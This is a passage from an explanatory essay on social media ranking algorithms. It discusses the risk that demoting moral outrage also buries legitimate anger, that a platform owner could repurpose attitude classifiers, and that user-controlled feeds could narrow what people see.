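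Legitimate anger is harder to protect. If Gold's mayor stole the bridge money, a furious post about it would be true and useful. A ranker that demotes moral outrage would push the post down, and so would a bridging ranker if Gold's supporters refused to approve of it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite reports from members of minority groups that platforms treated their posts as hate speech when they quoted racist abuse to condemn it. Stray and colleagues say they want conflict to become constructive, not to disappear, but their best-performing feed counted moral outrage against a post, whatever caused the outrage.

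A partial answer is to demote narrower categories of post, such as calls for violence or contempt for a party's voters, and leave anger at officials alone. Piccardi and colleagues' method could do this because it labels each attitude separately. But a platform's owner could misuse this flexibility by replacing the eight categories with "criticism of the owner", and the software would work just as well. That risk is one argument for giving users the controls, as Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, proposes in Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025).

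User control again raises the worry about isolation, because people who choose their own values may end up seeing only posts that share them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can turn a value down compared with other users, or adding posts that express opposing values but that many people still appreciate. The second remedy resembles the stereotype-defying feed in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which users liked less than their normal one. It is unknown whether people would drift into narrower feeds, or still adjust the sliders after the first week, because the participants who had sliders used them for only one session.
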